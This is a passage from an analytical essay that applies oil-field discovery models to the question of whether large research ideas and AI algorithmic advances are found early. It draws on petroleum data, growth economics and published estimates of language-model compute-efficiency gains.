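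The article's best example is the Middle East, where the first 1,920 wildcats found 723 billion barrels by 1980 and the next 1,760 found only 32 billion by 2000. Discoveries fell from about 377 million barrels per well to 18 million, which the geologist Jean Laherrère took as proof that the region had little left. But drilling in Iran and Iraq collapsed after the two countries went to war in 1980, while companies drilled more in less promising countries such as Oman, Syria and Yemen. Some of the decline therefore came from where companies drilled, although the article has no well data to show how much.

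The latest part of the world curve is flatter again. Rystad's figures show discoveries falling from more than 20 billion barrels of oil equivalent a year in the early 2010s to slightly over 8 billion a year since 2020, and about 5.5 billion a year between 2023 and September 2025. The International Energy Agency puts recent annual discoveries at just under 10 billion barrels of oil plus 1,000 billion cubic metres of gas. That is about 16 billion barrels of oil equivalent, roughly twice Rystad's average since 2020, so the current level of discoveries is less certain than the decline.

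Annual totals also depend on how much companies drill. Flowers and colleagues count 388 exploration wells in 2025, against an average of 633 a year for 2021 to 2025. Individual finds give better evidence about size. *High-impact wells*, by Mahajan, Anurag and Selvaraju, reports four discoveries in the American part of the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, totalling about 170 million barrels, and three in Mexico, totalling about 68 million. These average 43 million and 23 million barrels, far below the size of a giant field. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Minor increase in oil and gas resources on the NCS* lists a gas find for September 2026 that holds the equivalent of 1 to 15 million barrels.

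Mahajan and colleagues expect North American finds to stay small unless companies gain access to new plays or become much more successful. *Is Hydrocarbon Exploration Running Out of Resources to Find* (2017) instead attributes shrinking discoveries worldwide to a shortage of geologists with new ideas. The Johan Sverdrup field shows that a lack of new ideas can leave a large field undiscovered, but the world totals don't show whether discoveries are shrinking because geologists lack ideas or because few large fields remain.

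### Fixing the boundaries before the forecast

A forecaster who can redraw a play after the fact can explain away every late giant by narrowing the old play to exclude it and calling it the first find of a new one. All giants then come early by definition, and the model predicts nothing. A forecaster of AI advances could do the same by calling every late jump the start of a new paradigm.

To prevent this, the forecaster should fix the boundaries in advance:

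1. Write down the rock layers, the types of trap, the area on the map and the greatest water and drilling depths that the play includes, and date the document.
2. Count a later field as part of the play if a well within those limits could have found it, whatever geologists later conclude about how the oil got there.
3. Name any ground left out because oil seems unlikely there, and state that the forecast doesn't cover it.
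4. Forecast the opening of new plays separately, and check both forecasts against what happens.

For past discoveries, the analyst should take a play's boundaries from a map or report published before the find. A play defined in 1976 as Jurassic sandstones in the Norwegian North Sea would include Johan Sverdrup, so its late discovery would count against the model. If the definition had left out the Utsira High, where the field lies, the discovery would not count against the model, but the forecast would have openly excluded that area.

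A forecast limited to a very narrow play is safe but almost useless, so new plays need a separate forecast. As a rough starting point, World Oil's deepwater history describes four waves of discoveries between the mid-1970s and 2008: the Campos basin and the Gulf of Mexico in the mid-1980s, West Africa in the mid-1990s, the Asia-Pacific region in the early 2000s, and then the Santos pre-salt. If such waves arrive at random at a constant rate of four in 33 years, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is about 70 percent. Not every wave includes a giant field, and the rate will fall if the world runs out of unexplored basins. Even so, if the chance that a giant remains in the old plays is about 1 percent, new plays would account for nearly all the chance of finding another.

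### An experiment with a known answer

Real regions make poor tests of methods for estimating oil resources because nobody learns the true total for decades. Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, avoided this problem by simulating the world's oil industry from 1900 to 2100. In the simulation, technology, prices, demand and substitute fuels affected one another. It started with slightly more than 5,000 billion barrels in the ground, and by 2100 the industry had produced about 2,700 billion. They then applied two estimation methods to the simulated data available at successive dates and compared the estimates with that total.

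The life-cycle method of the geologist M. King Hubbert fits an S-shaped logistic curve to cumulative proved discoveries (past production plus recoverable reserves). If Q_t is the amount proved by year t and Q* is the final total, then ln(Q*/Q_t − 1) should fall in a straight line over time. Sterman and Richardson tried different values of Q* and kept the one that gave the straightest line.

The other method was geologic analogy, which the US Geological Survey had used. It takes the oil yield of explored areas, assumes a related yield for unexplored ones, and adds an allowance for better recovery. Both methods used accurate data on past production and reserves, so bad records did not cause the errors in either.

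The estimate from geologic analogy rose from almost 600 billion barrels in 1940 to 3,280 billion in 1980 and about 3,550 billion around 2010, more than 30 percent above the amount finally produced. It was too high mainly because the method projected past improvements in recovery too far and was slow to reflect falling yields. The method predicted that companies would extract up to 73 percent of the oil in place, but the true long-run figure was 59 percent. In 1980, its predicted yield from new exploration was 36 percent above the actual yield.

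Early estimates from Hubbert's method were also far too high. With data up to 1970, the best fit gave an infinite amount of oil, because growing demand and better technology were still speeding up discovery. The estimate fell to between 5,500 and 6,500 billion barrels in 1980 and came within 11 percent of the true value by 2000, about twenty years before simulated production peaked.

The result comes from one scenario, and Sterman and Richardson did not test a discovery-process model. Their simulation also treats oil as a continuous quantity rather than as separate fields, so it can't produce a giant field found late. But between 1900 and 1940, the simulated yield rose from about 60 barrels per foot drilled to nearly 200, even though the amount left to find was shrinking the whole time. Rising yields early in a curve are therefore weak evidence that a pool is open, since better tools can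 produce them in a closed one.

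## Checking whether research ideas meet the model's assumptions

The discovery-process model applies to research only if possible ideas form a fixed set of separate items and the size of each doesn't depend on when someone finds it. Ideas may not meet these conditions as oil fields do. An oil field exists before anyone drills for it, lies in one place, and holds the same oil whether a company finds it in 1950 or in 2010. The model also requires that finding an idea removes it from the set and that larger ideas are easier to find. This last condition matters most for the chance of a late large jump. If larger ideas aren't easier to find, a long search gives little reason to think that the largest have already been found.

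### Whether the set is fixed

A fixed set of ideas is most plausible for a narrow task. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares research to musical styles. Musicians can't make as much original progressive rock today as they did in the 1970s, and engineers may likewise run out of ideas for fitting more transistors onto a chip. A musical style or a type of chip corresponds to a play in oil exploration.

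Economists call the depletion of ideas *fishing out*, as in a lake where each catch leaves fewer fish. Charles Jones put it into a growth model in 1995, which Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, set out. In Jones's own notation, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × H × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, H is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder, which is fishing out. If φ is positive, earlier advances help later ones. Only when φ is 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, does a constant number of researchers produce constant percentage growth.

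According to the figures in *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, φ is about −2 if fishing out alone explains the American growth record. With that value, each time technology doubles, the amount a researcher adds to it falls to a quarter, and the percentage a researcher adds falls to an eighth. But the model treats technology as one continuous quantity, so it doesn't give the sizes of individual discoveries.

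The strongest case against a fixed set of ideas is that ideas are made from other ideas. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models research as crossing old ideas, the way an agricultural station crosses plant varieties, so each discovery adds new combinations to the pool.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a small example. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs work, researchers who test them all gain 49 ideas, for a total of 149. The 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. At the same success rate, the second round yields 60 ideas and the third yields 107. Researchers test every available pair in each round, yet they face more untested pairs in the next. Weitzman concludes that growth is limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's capacity to turn them into something usable.

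The count assumes that later pairs are as promising as early ones. If researchers tried the best pairs first, the success rate would fall and the supply could still run out. Clancy (2018), in *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, models firms that use up the best combinations but also learn which technologies go together. He tests the model on more than 80 years of American patents, using 13,517 patent-office categories as the components, and finds a pattern consistent with both effects.

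It is unclear whether new combinations still refill the pool as fast as they once did. Clancy's *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* finds that patents have made fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. But *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites research in which the share of patents based on a novel combination rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to over 75 percent in recent decades. The two studies measure novelty differently, so both could be right.

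New instruments also enlarge the pool. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues on VoxEU that they let scientists see things that would otherwise be invisible. Before the telescope, for instance, no amount of effort would have revealed the moons of Jupiter.

A closed pool of ideas is a reasonable assumption for one task with settled tools, but a poor one for a whole science. Counting every possible idea would make the pool fixed in principle, but that pool would include ideas nobody can reach yet, and past discoveries give little evidence about how many of these there are or how large they are.

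### Whether ideas are separate items

Oil companies sometimes disagree about whether two accumulations are one field, as they did at Johan Sverdrup, but further drilling can settle the question. Patents offer the closest equivalent for deciding what counts as one idea, because an examiner considers each application separately and compares it with what came before. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes patent research in which the elevator, the typewriter and the telephone each appear as a single breakthrough.

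The printing press is a harder case. Jones describes it as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. A historian could count it as one enormous idea or as the last of several modest ones, and no further evidence would show which count is correct. The choice matters because only the first count puts a giant in the record.

Ideas that work only together cause a related problem. Suppose two methods have no effect alone but improve efficiency tenfold when combined. The first one found would look like a dry hole and the second like a giant field, so the record would show a large late advance even though neither method matters more than the other.

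### Whether size depends on the date

The assumption that an idea's size doesn't depend on when it is found is more plausible if size is measured as a percentage improvement. For example, a new seed might raise a farm's yield by 10 percent and a better planting method might raise it by 20 percent, whichever comes first. Together they would raise it by 32 percent.

The assumption that each find has a fixed size fails when ideas compete. Suppose a factory's output is 100 and inventors can find three rival techniques, which would raise it to 110, 130 and 200. If they find the techniques in that order, the gains are 10, 18 and 54 percent. If they find the best technique first, the gain is 100 percent and the other two add nothing. The same three ideas can therefore produce rising or falling gains, and the size of the largest gain depends on what people were already using.

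An idea's measured size also depends on whether people adopt it. Works in Progress argues that nuclear energy has disappointed since the middle of the twentieth century because of politics, not technical limits. Its measured contribution to national output would have been larger in a country that welcomed it. Measuring technical performance instead of economic output avoids this problem but not the one posed by rival techniques.

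### Whether larger ideas are easier to find

Large oil fields are easier to find partly because they cover more ground. Ideas don't cover an area, so an idea's value can make it easier to find only if valuable ideas attract more searching, can be recognised early or can be reached in more ways.

A visible need attracts more searching. According to a VoxEU article by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, the chip industry treats Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years, as a goal. Firms pay for research on denser chips because the reward is obvious. That reward identifies a valuable problem but not which solutions are valuable, so the money also pays for approaches that fail or bring only small gains. A visible need therefore raises the chance of finding every idea that bears on the problem, large or small.

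Researchers may also be able to tell good solutions from bad ones before testing them. Jones points out that chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining the billions of positions that a computer checks. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. If experts can judge an idea's value this way, they will try the more valuable ones sooner, and the discoverability exponent β will be above 0.

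An idea is also easier to find when many routes lead to it. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, which suggests that someone would soon have invented it even if one of them had given up. A very general idea may be both valuable and easy to reach, because people in many fields can come across it. But minor ideas can have many routes too, and people are more likely to remember simultaneous inventions that became famous, so such cases don't show that value itself made an idea easy to find.

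The most serious objection is that a large idea may need parts that don't exist yet. Nobody could have built Gutenberg's press without paper, however great the demand for books. The waiting time for such an idea starts only when the last of its missing parts exists.

In the invented play of 111 fields, with β at 1, the one giant had only a 0.6 percent chance of remaining undiscovered after about 10 finds. If the giant were instead an idea whose last prerequisite appeared when nine-tenths of the search was already over, only the last tenth of the effort could have found it, and its chance of remaining undiscovered would be 60 percent.

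People may also see an idea and miss its value. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould produced a substance that killed bacteria, but penicillin's medical value became clear only after a team at Oxford took up the work about a decade later. That value can't have attracted much effort while hardly anyone recognised it. If researchers treat a giant of size 100 as if it were size 10, it gets a tenth of the attention it deserves and again has a 60 percent chance of remaining. If they misjudge one giant in ten this badly and judge the rest correctly, the overall chance that a given giant remains rises from 0.6 percent to about 6.5 percent.

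Larger ideas could even be harder to find. Jones cites evidence that research teams have been growing and that patents have been combining more technologies. If the most valuable ideas need the most parts, they will tend to come late. That would correspond to a β below 0, for which the oil model predicts finds that grow over time.

A positive β is therefore most plausible when researchers know what they want, have the tools to get it and can judge an approach with little effort. Chip density may be an example. For ideas that depend on missing parts or have no obvious use, β could be close to 0 or negative. The rough value of 0.86 from the Denver basin doesn't help estimate β for research ideas, because it came largely from the physical area of the fields.

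### Whether a discovery removes an idea

Works in Progress notes that people can invent fire, the wheel or the flint axe only once. Once an idea is published, everyone can use it, so a second person who has it adds nothing, just as hitting the same patch again adds nothing in the dart game.

Ideas can return to the pool of undiscovered ideas if people forget them. Works in Progress notes that Europe took more than 1,000 years to surpass Roman technology for growing and transporting enough food to support large cities. Secrecy has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because when a firm hides a method, its rivals have to look for it themselves. An analyst can handle both cases by counting only the first discovery of each idea, as long as records of it survive.

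A bigger difference from oil is that researchers can keep using a known idea to make new ones. Jones cites a finding that more than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. For published research, the model's safest assumption is probably that an idea leaves the pool once it is discovered, but each discovery may also add several new ideas to the pool.

### Discoveries that get rarer without getting smaller

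Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, treats research as repeated draws from a fixed distribution of techniques and assumes that researchers can't aim for the better ones. A draw counts as a discovery only if it beats the best technique so far. *Innovation as a search process*, a short note on the model, calls the other draws false starts.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the published version of Kortum's model, reports that the number of American researchers rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Kortum wanted to explain why. In his model, each discovery raises the standard that the next has to beat, so keeping patenting constant takes more and more research. Constant growth from a constant number of patents also requires each patent to bring the same percentage improvement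 on average. Kortum showed that this happens if the techniques follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of techniques better than q is proportional to 1/q^θ.

The average improvement is then 1/(θ − 1), no matter how good the best technique already is. If θ is 3, the average discovery is a 50 percent improvement. Once the best technique has doubled in quality, only an eighth as many draws beat it, so each researcher makes an eighth as many discoveries, though they are still 50 percent improvements on average.

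Jones shows how much this depends on the tail of the distribution. After K draws, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever continuous distribution the draws come from. Discoveries therefore become rarer at the same rate whether the tail is heavy or thin, but their sizes change differently. The next table illustrates this by comparing a Pareto distribution (θ = 3) with an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail. It assumes that the best technique so far has the typical value for that number of draws.

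| | Pareto, after 1,000 draws | Pareto, after 1 million draws | Exponential, after 1,000 draws | Exponential, after 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next draw beats the best | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Average improvement when it does | 50% | 50% | 14% | 7% |
| Chance that an improvement at least doubles the best | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

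We can't tell whether ideas come from a Pareto or an exponential distribution if we know only that success has become a thousand times rarer. But with the Pareto distribution, one discovery in eight still doubles the previous best, while with the exponential distribution a doubling has become almost impossible. If the number of draws grows by the same percentage each year, the Pareto distribution produces large jumps at a steady rate indefinitely.

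The model's assumption of a fixed distribution is also open to doubt. *Innovation as a search process* points out that researchers learn to look for more advanced technologies as the state of the art improves. If the worst technique they consider improves in step with the best one in use, a constant number of researchers makes discoveries at a constant rate, so the effort per discovery doesn't rise.

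### Eighteen times as many researchers

The measurements Karnofsky summarised come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They define research productivity as the percentage growth in some outcome divided by the effective number of researchers, and usually calculate that number by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage. If ideas were equally easy to find at all times, research productivity would stay constant.

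Under Moore's law, chip density grew steadily at about 35 percent a year, but by 2014 sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year. It fell by about 5 percent a year for seed yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms in a large sample.

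Bloom and colleagues also checked whether new fields make up for declines in old ones, as new plays can in oil. For the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Almost all of that fall comes from the increase in effort, since growth slowed by less than a factor of two. New fields may have kept growth going, but the same rate of growth now takes far more research effort than it did in the 1930s.

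In their VoxEU article, the four economists compare research with oil. They write that optimists and pessimists both argue about how much is left in the ground, when the more useful question is what it would cost to extract. Geologists kept predicting that oil production would peak, and then deep-sea fields and shale oil surprised them. These newer sources cost more, and so do new ideas. The economists also allow that researchers may be chipping at a hard patch of rock that will soon give way. Their comparison is about the cost of extraction, not the order in which companies find large and small fields.

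### Rising cost and shrinking size

Bloom and colleagues define one idea as a fixed percentage improvement on average, so their findings can't show whether individual ideas have shrunk. They call this definition a convenient choice and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

Research productivity can fall by the same amount whether ideas stay the same size, become smaller or become larger. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 researchers once doubled chip density with ten ideas, each worth about 7 percent, and 18,000 researchers now double it in the same time. They might still need ten ideas worth about 7 percent each, but with 18 times as much work per idea. They might need 180 ideas worth about 0.4 percent each, with the same amount of work per idea as before. Or they might get the whole doubling from a single idea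 after many failures. Research productivity falls 18-fold in all three cases.

An analyst needs a count of ideas as well as the total improvement to distinguish these cases. Jones uses patents as the count. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's steady flow of large ideas. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the US Patent Office granted another 204,000 to foreign inventors. Jones calculates that if each patent still brought the same percentage improvement, growth should have risen about eightfold, but it didn't.

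Jones concludes that the evidence fits a recombination model with a thin tail better than it fits Kortum's model. In Jones's model, researchers test all 2^N recipes possible from N ingredients, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and 20 give about a million. This expansion is fast enough to sustain exponential growth even though the typical percentage improvement steadily shrinks. Late giants are very unlikely in this model even though the pool is fully open, so an open pool alone doesn't imply large jumps.

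Legal changes have made patenting more common, so a patent today may not mean the same thing as one in 1915. Jones therefore also looks at *breakthrough patents*, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Their number rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980. This suggests that even an important idea now adds less to growth than it once did. But the measure is based on wording, so it can't show how much any one breakthrough improved a technology.

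### Other reasons for the rising cost

Finding new ideas can take more effort even when many large ones remain. Bloom and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones), which found that inventors had become older at their first patent and were working in larger teams. He attributed this to a *burden of knowledge*, since each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Under this explanation, a large idea may still be waiting, but people need more training to reach it.

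Works in Progress suggests that society may have become worse at making discoveries. It attributes this to the growth of academic research, where scientists compete for citations and, by some estimates, spend nearly half their time on grant applications, and to housing costs that keep people out of the most innovative cities. In *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, a summary of their results in MIT Sloan Management Review, Bloom and colleagues mention "me too" drugs, which win customers from a rival but barely improve on existing treatments. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu in which average productivity falls because a growing research sector recruits people who are less suited to it.

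Most of these explanations resemble the declining skill in Meisner and Demirmen's model rather than exhaustion. If research is getting harder because of the burden of knowledge or bad incentives, that is only weak evidence that the large ideas are gone. Better training, institutions or tools could then help researchers find some of them.

Other critics doubt that ideas have become harder to find at all. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts the data but notes that infinitely many combinations of parameters would fit them. For example, researchers may duplicate more of each other's work, or regulation may keep good ideas out of use. Bloom and colleagues hold those other parameters constant and attribute the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. Asterisk gives the example of farmers who don't buy improved seeds. Their yields would stagnate, and the method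 would count this as a failure of research even if plant breeders were as successful as ever.

Fort and colleagues tried to separate the two steps by linking patents to records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Both patents and breakthrough patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent typically gained about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by 2016. They also found that the link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth hadn't weakened, and that growth from other sources had declined. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas could be both more important and harder to find.

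This is good evidence against the view that ideas are simply running out, but it doesn't show that individual ideas are as large as they used to be. Fort and colleagues compare productivity growth with the percentage growth in a firm's stock of patents. A firm with 100 patents needs one more to grow its stock by 1 percent, and a firm with 1,000 needs ten. If firms' stocks have grown, an unchanged link between the two growth rates means that each patent now raises productivity by a smaller percentage. Fort and colleagues could therefore be right that ideas are no harder to find even if the typical idea has become smaller, as Jones argues.

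## Building a discovery record for AI advances

To test whether AI advances have become smaller, an analyst needs a list of them with a date and a size for each. Language models offer the best data because researchers have published the sizes of several innovations in one unit, the *compute-efficiency gain*. This is the factor by which an innovation cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A method that lets developers train an equally good model with half the computation has a gain of 2×.

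### From one total to separate finds

In 2024 Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that better algorithms had made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They compared the performance of hundreds of models with the computation used to train them, and credited algorithms with the improvement that extra computation didn't explain. Their estimate combines the advances into one total, like a figure for all the oil discovered in a region that doesn't list the individual fields.

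Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the individual advances that correspond to oil fields. They studied the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced, which reads text one word at a time. Most of their tests were *ablation* experiments. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same score.

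No single component gave a gain as large as 2×, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since 2017 predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

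At this small scale, the measured gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer was 7.9×. The team then included published estimates for three changes it hadn't tested: about 2× for *mixture of experts* (a design that uses only part of the network for each word), about 3× for better training data, and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplied together, these gains came to about 76×, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

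### A gain that grows with computation

The team next trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted this formula to the best results:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's error in predicting text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in its training. The 1.9 is error that no model can remove, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as computation increases and its lead widens. The lead was 7.9× at an easy target and 29× at a harder one. It was about 77× when extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2017. The lead grows about 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in computation, based on the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues report.

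A Transformer with 2017-style components had an α of 0.089, close to the modern value. The later components therefore seem to save about the same share of computation at every scale.

The team found one other gain that depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, using a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula for the gain from this correction at any scale. The gain is about 1.0×, or no gain, at 3 × 10^18 operations, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7× at 10^23.

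At the 2023 scale of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the switch to the Transformer is worth 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and everything else together 2.6×, which multiply to about 3,360×. Measured in doublings, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and the Chinchilla correction for 16 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, summarised by the team's laboratory, MIT FutureTech, the two together accounted for 91 percent at a 2025 scale of 2 × 10^23 operations.

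These totals depend on extrapolating the LSTM experiments, which stopped below 10^17 operations, by about five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 figure. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in a review for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI trends. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also acknowledge that few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in every variant they tried, so the finding that progress was concentrated in those changes is more believable than the total.

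### Eight finds in order

The published gains are enough for a short discovery record. Each year below is when researchers introduced the idea or brought it into wide use. The 2017 column assumes about 3 × 10^18 operations, and gains that appear not to depend on scale are the same in both columns.

| Innovation | Year | Gain at 2017 scale | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, a method of adjusting parameters during training | 2014 | 1.67× | 1.67× |
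| Transformer in place of LSTM | 2017 | 77× | 352× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep values inside the network stable | 2019 | 1.09× | 1.09× |
| Stabilising values before each layer instead of after it | 2020 | 1.87× | 1.87× |
| SwiGLU, a new form of the network's basic calculation | 2020 | 1.17× | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 2021 | 1.44× | 1.44× |
| Mixture of experts | 2021 | up to 2× | up to 2× |
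| Chinchilla balance of model size and data | 2022 | 1.0× | 3.7× |

All the figures come from Gundlach and colleagues. They took the mixture-of-experts figure from other studies, and the Chinchilla figure for 2017 is calculated from their formula.

Converting the table's gains to doublings makes it easier to plot a creaming curve, because doublings can be added. At 2023 scale, the curve stands at 0.7 doublings after Adam, rises to 9.2 with the Transformer, and then climbs slowly to 13.9. The final total is too high because the gains overlap, but the curve clearly has one very tall step near the start, followed by a gentle slope.

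The oil model predicts an early giant, but one case is weak evidence. If the eight innovations had arrived in random order, the largest would still have been among the first two a quarter of the time. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the ideas that led to the LSTM, and a record that began in the 1980s would put the Transformer much later in the sequence.

A simple test of whether later innovations are smaller is to compare every pair from different years. There are 26 such pairs, so with no trend the earlier innovation should be larger in about 13. It is larger in 16 pairs at 2017 scale, a slight sign of decline, and in 10 at 2023 scale, a slight sign of the opposite. Both counts are too close to 13 to be much evidence of a trend. They differ only because of the Chinchilla correction, which is the smallest entry at 2017 scale and the second-largest at 2023 scale.

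The record also lacks a good measure of search effort. An oil analyst counts dry holes, but AI researchers rarely publish failed ideas. Years are a poor substitute because the number of researchers has grown. Computation used in experiments could be another measure, but the figures are mostly private. The table therefore shows only the order of the finds, not how much work went into each one or how much searching has gone on since the last one.

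The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to a single, well-defined play. Since May 2024, its entrants have competed to train one small model to a set level of error as quickly as possible. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) shared a statistical analysis of the records, summarised by a language model. Training time fell roughly as a power of the record number, with an exponent of −0.80 at first and −0.53 after about the 12th record. On those figures, the 6th record cut the time by about 14 percent and the 21st by less than 3 percent. Finds seem to shrink when the task, data and model are fixed, although many records came from faster software for particular chips rather than better learning methods.

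### Why a fixed size fails

The discovery-process model gives each field a single size, which determines both how soon explorers find it and how much it adds to the total. The Chinchilla correction had no value for a developer working at 2017 scale, but it saves six-sevenths of the computation at 10^23 operations, so no single size can represent it in the model.

The value of the Transformer grew from 77× to 352× while the idea stayed the same. If an analyst credits the whole 352× to 2017, as petroleum analysts credit reserve growth to a field's discovery year, the Transformer is far larger than any recent advance. But the Transformer's additional gain exists only because developers later paid for much larger training runs, whereas the additional oil in a growing field was in the ground from the start.

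Progress can even appear or vanish depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers because the series includes no new inventions.

Scale also affects the order of discovery. Researchers usually try ideas on small models because large experiments are expensive. An idea that helps only at large scale then looks like a dry hole, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some such ideas may make small models worse. Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge and because finding it took many large runs. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look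 good at small scale but not at large scale.

If researchers use small trials to choose which ideas to pursue, an idea's value at large scale has little influence on when they find it. The discoverability exponent β for value at large scale could then be close to 0, even if researchers are very good at picking ideas that work on small models. This makes it more likely that they have missed an idea that would be very valuable at large scale.

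*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a better algorithm raises capability only if developers have enough computation to exploit it. A very large idea found late in the search could then produce no jump in capability until developers had built the necessary data centres.

### How fast the total is growing

Several other groups have estimated the total yearly gain from better software. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then estimated how quickly the computation needed for a given capability was falling.

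The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes gives progress of about 60× a year, so the computation needed to reach a given level halves every two months. According to Epoch AI's review, the median slope gives 16× a year.

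Byrnes works from a list of methods instead. He credits the Transformer with a huge gain, and thinks all later changes to the core learning method together gave probably less than 10× between 2018 and early 2026. He puts longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), hardware-specific software, better data and reasoning in separate categories. He says he isn't an expert and wrote the breakdown quickly.

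In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical public training recipe and a typical public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with the combinations.

| Source | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 estimate behind the 22,000× | 3× (range 1.5× to 64×) | Error in predicting text |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Experiments extended to the computation used each year |
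| Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 2× to 50×) | Combined benchmark scores |
| MIRI | 60× | Least computation to reach a known capability |
| Byrnes | about 1.3× since 2018 | Core learning methods only |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Recipes and data together, at 10^19 operations |
| Epoch AI's review | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | Ho's best guess, including work after initial training |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes *catch-up*, or how little computation developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. One way to catch up is *distillation*, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of the computation. Savings of this kind don't make the best models any better.

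A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models are more likely to have reasoning training. The author accepted the first two as important limitations. He replied that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, as the Transformer was, but conceded that the comparison may be unfair if newer models do more computation when they answer.

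The statistical estimates also have problems. Ho concedes that in his 2024 method he assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argues that true growth could be as much as nine times slower, a criticism Ho describes as potentially devastating.

None of these rates shows the size of a single innovation. Growth of 3× a year could come from six innovations worth 1.2× each or from one worth 3×. The list in Gundlach and colleagues' paper is less complete than the totals but is better evidence about large jumps.

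### Better data or better algorithms

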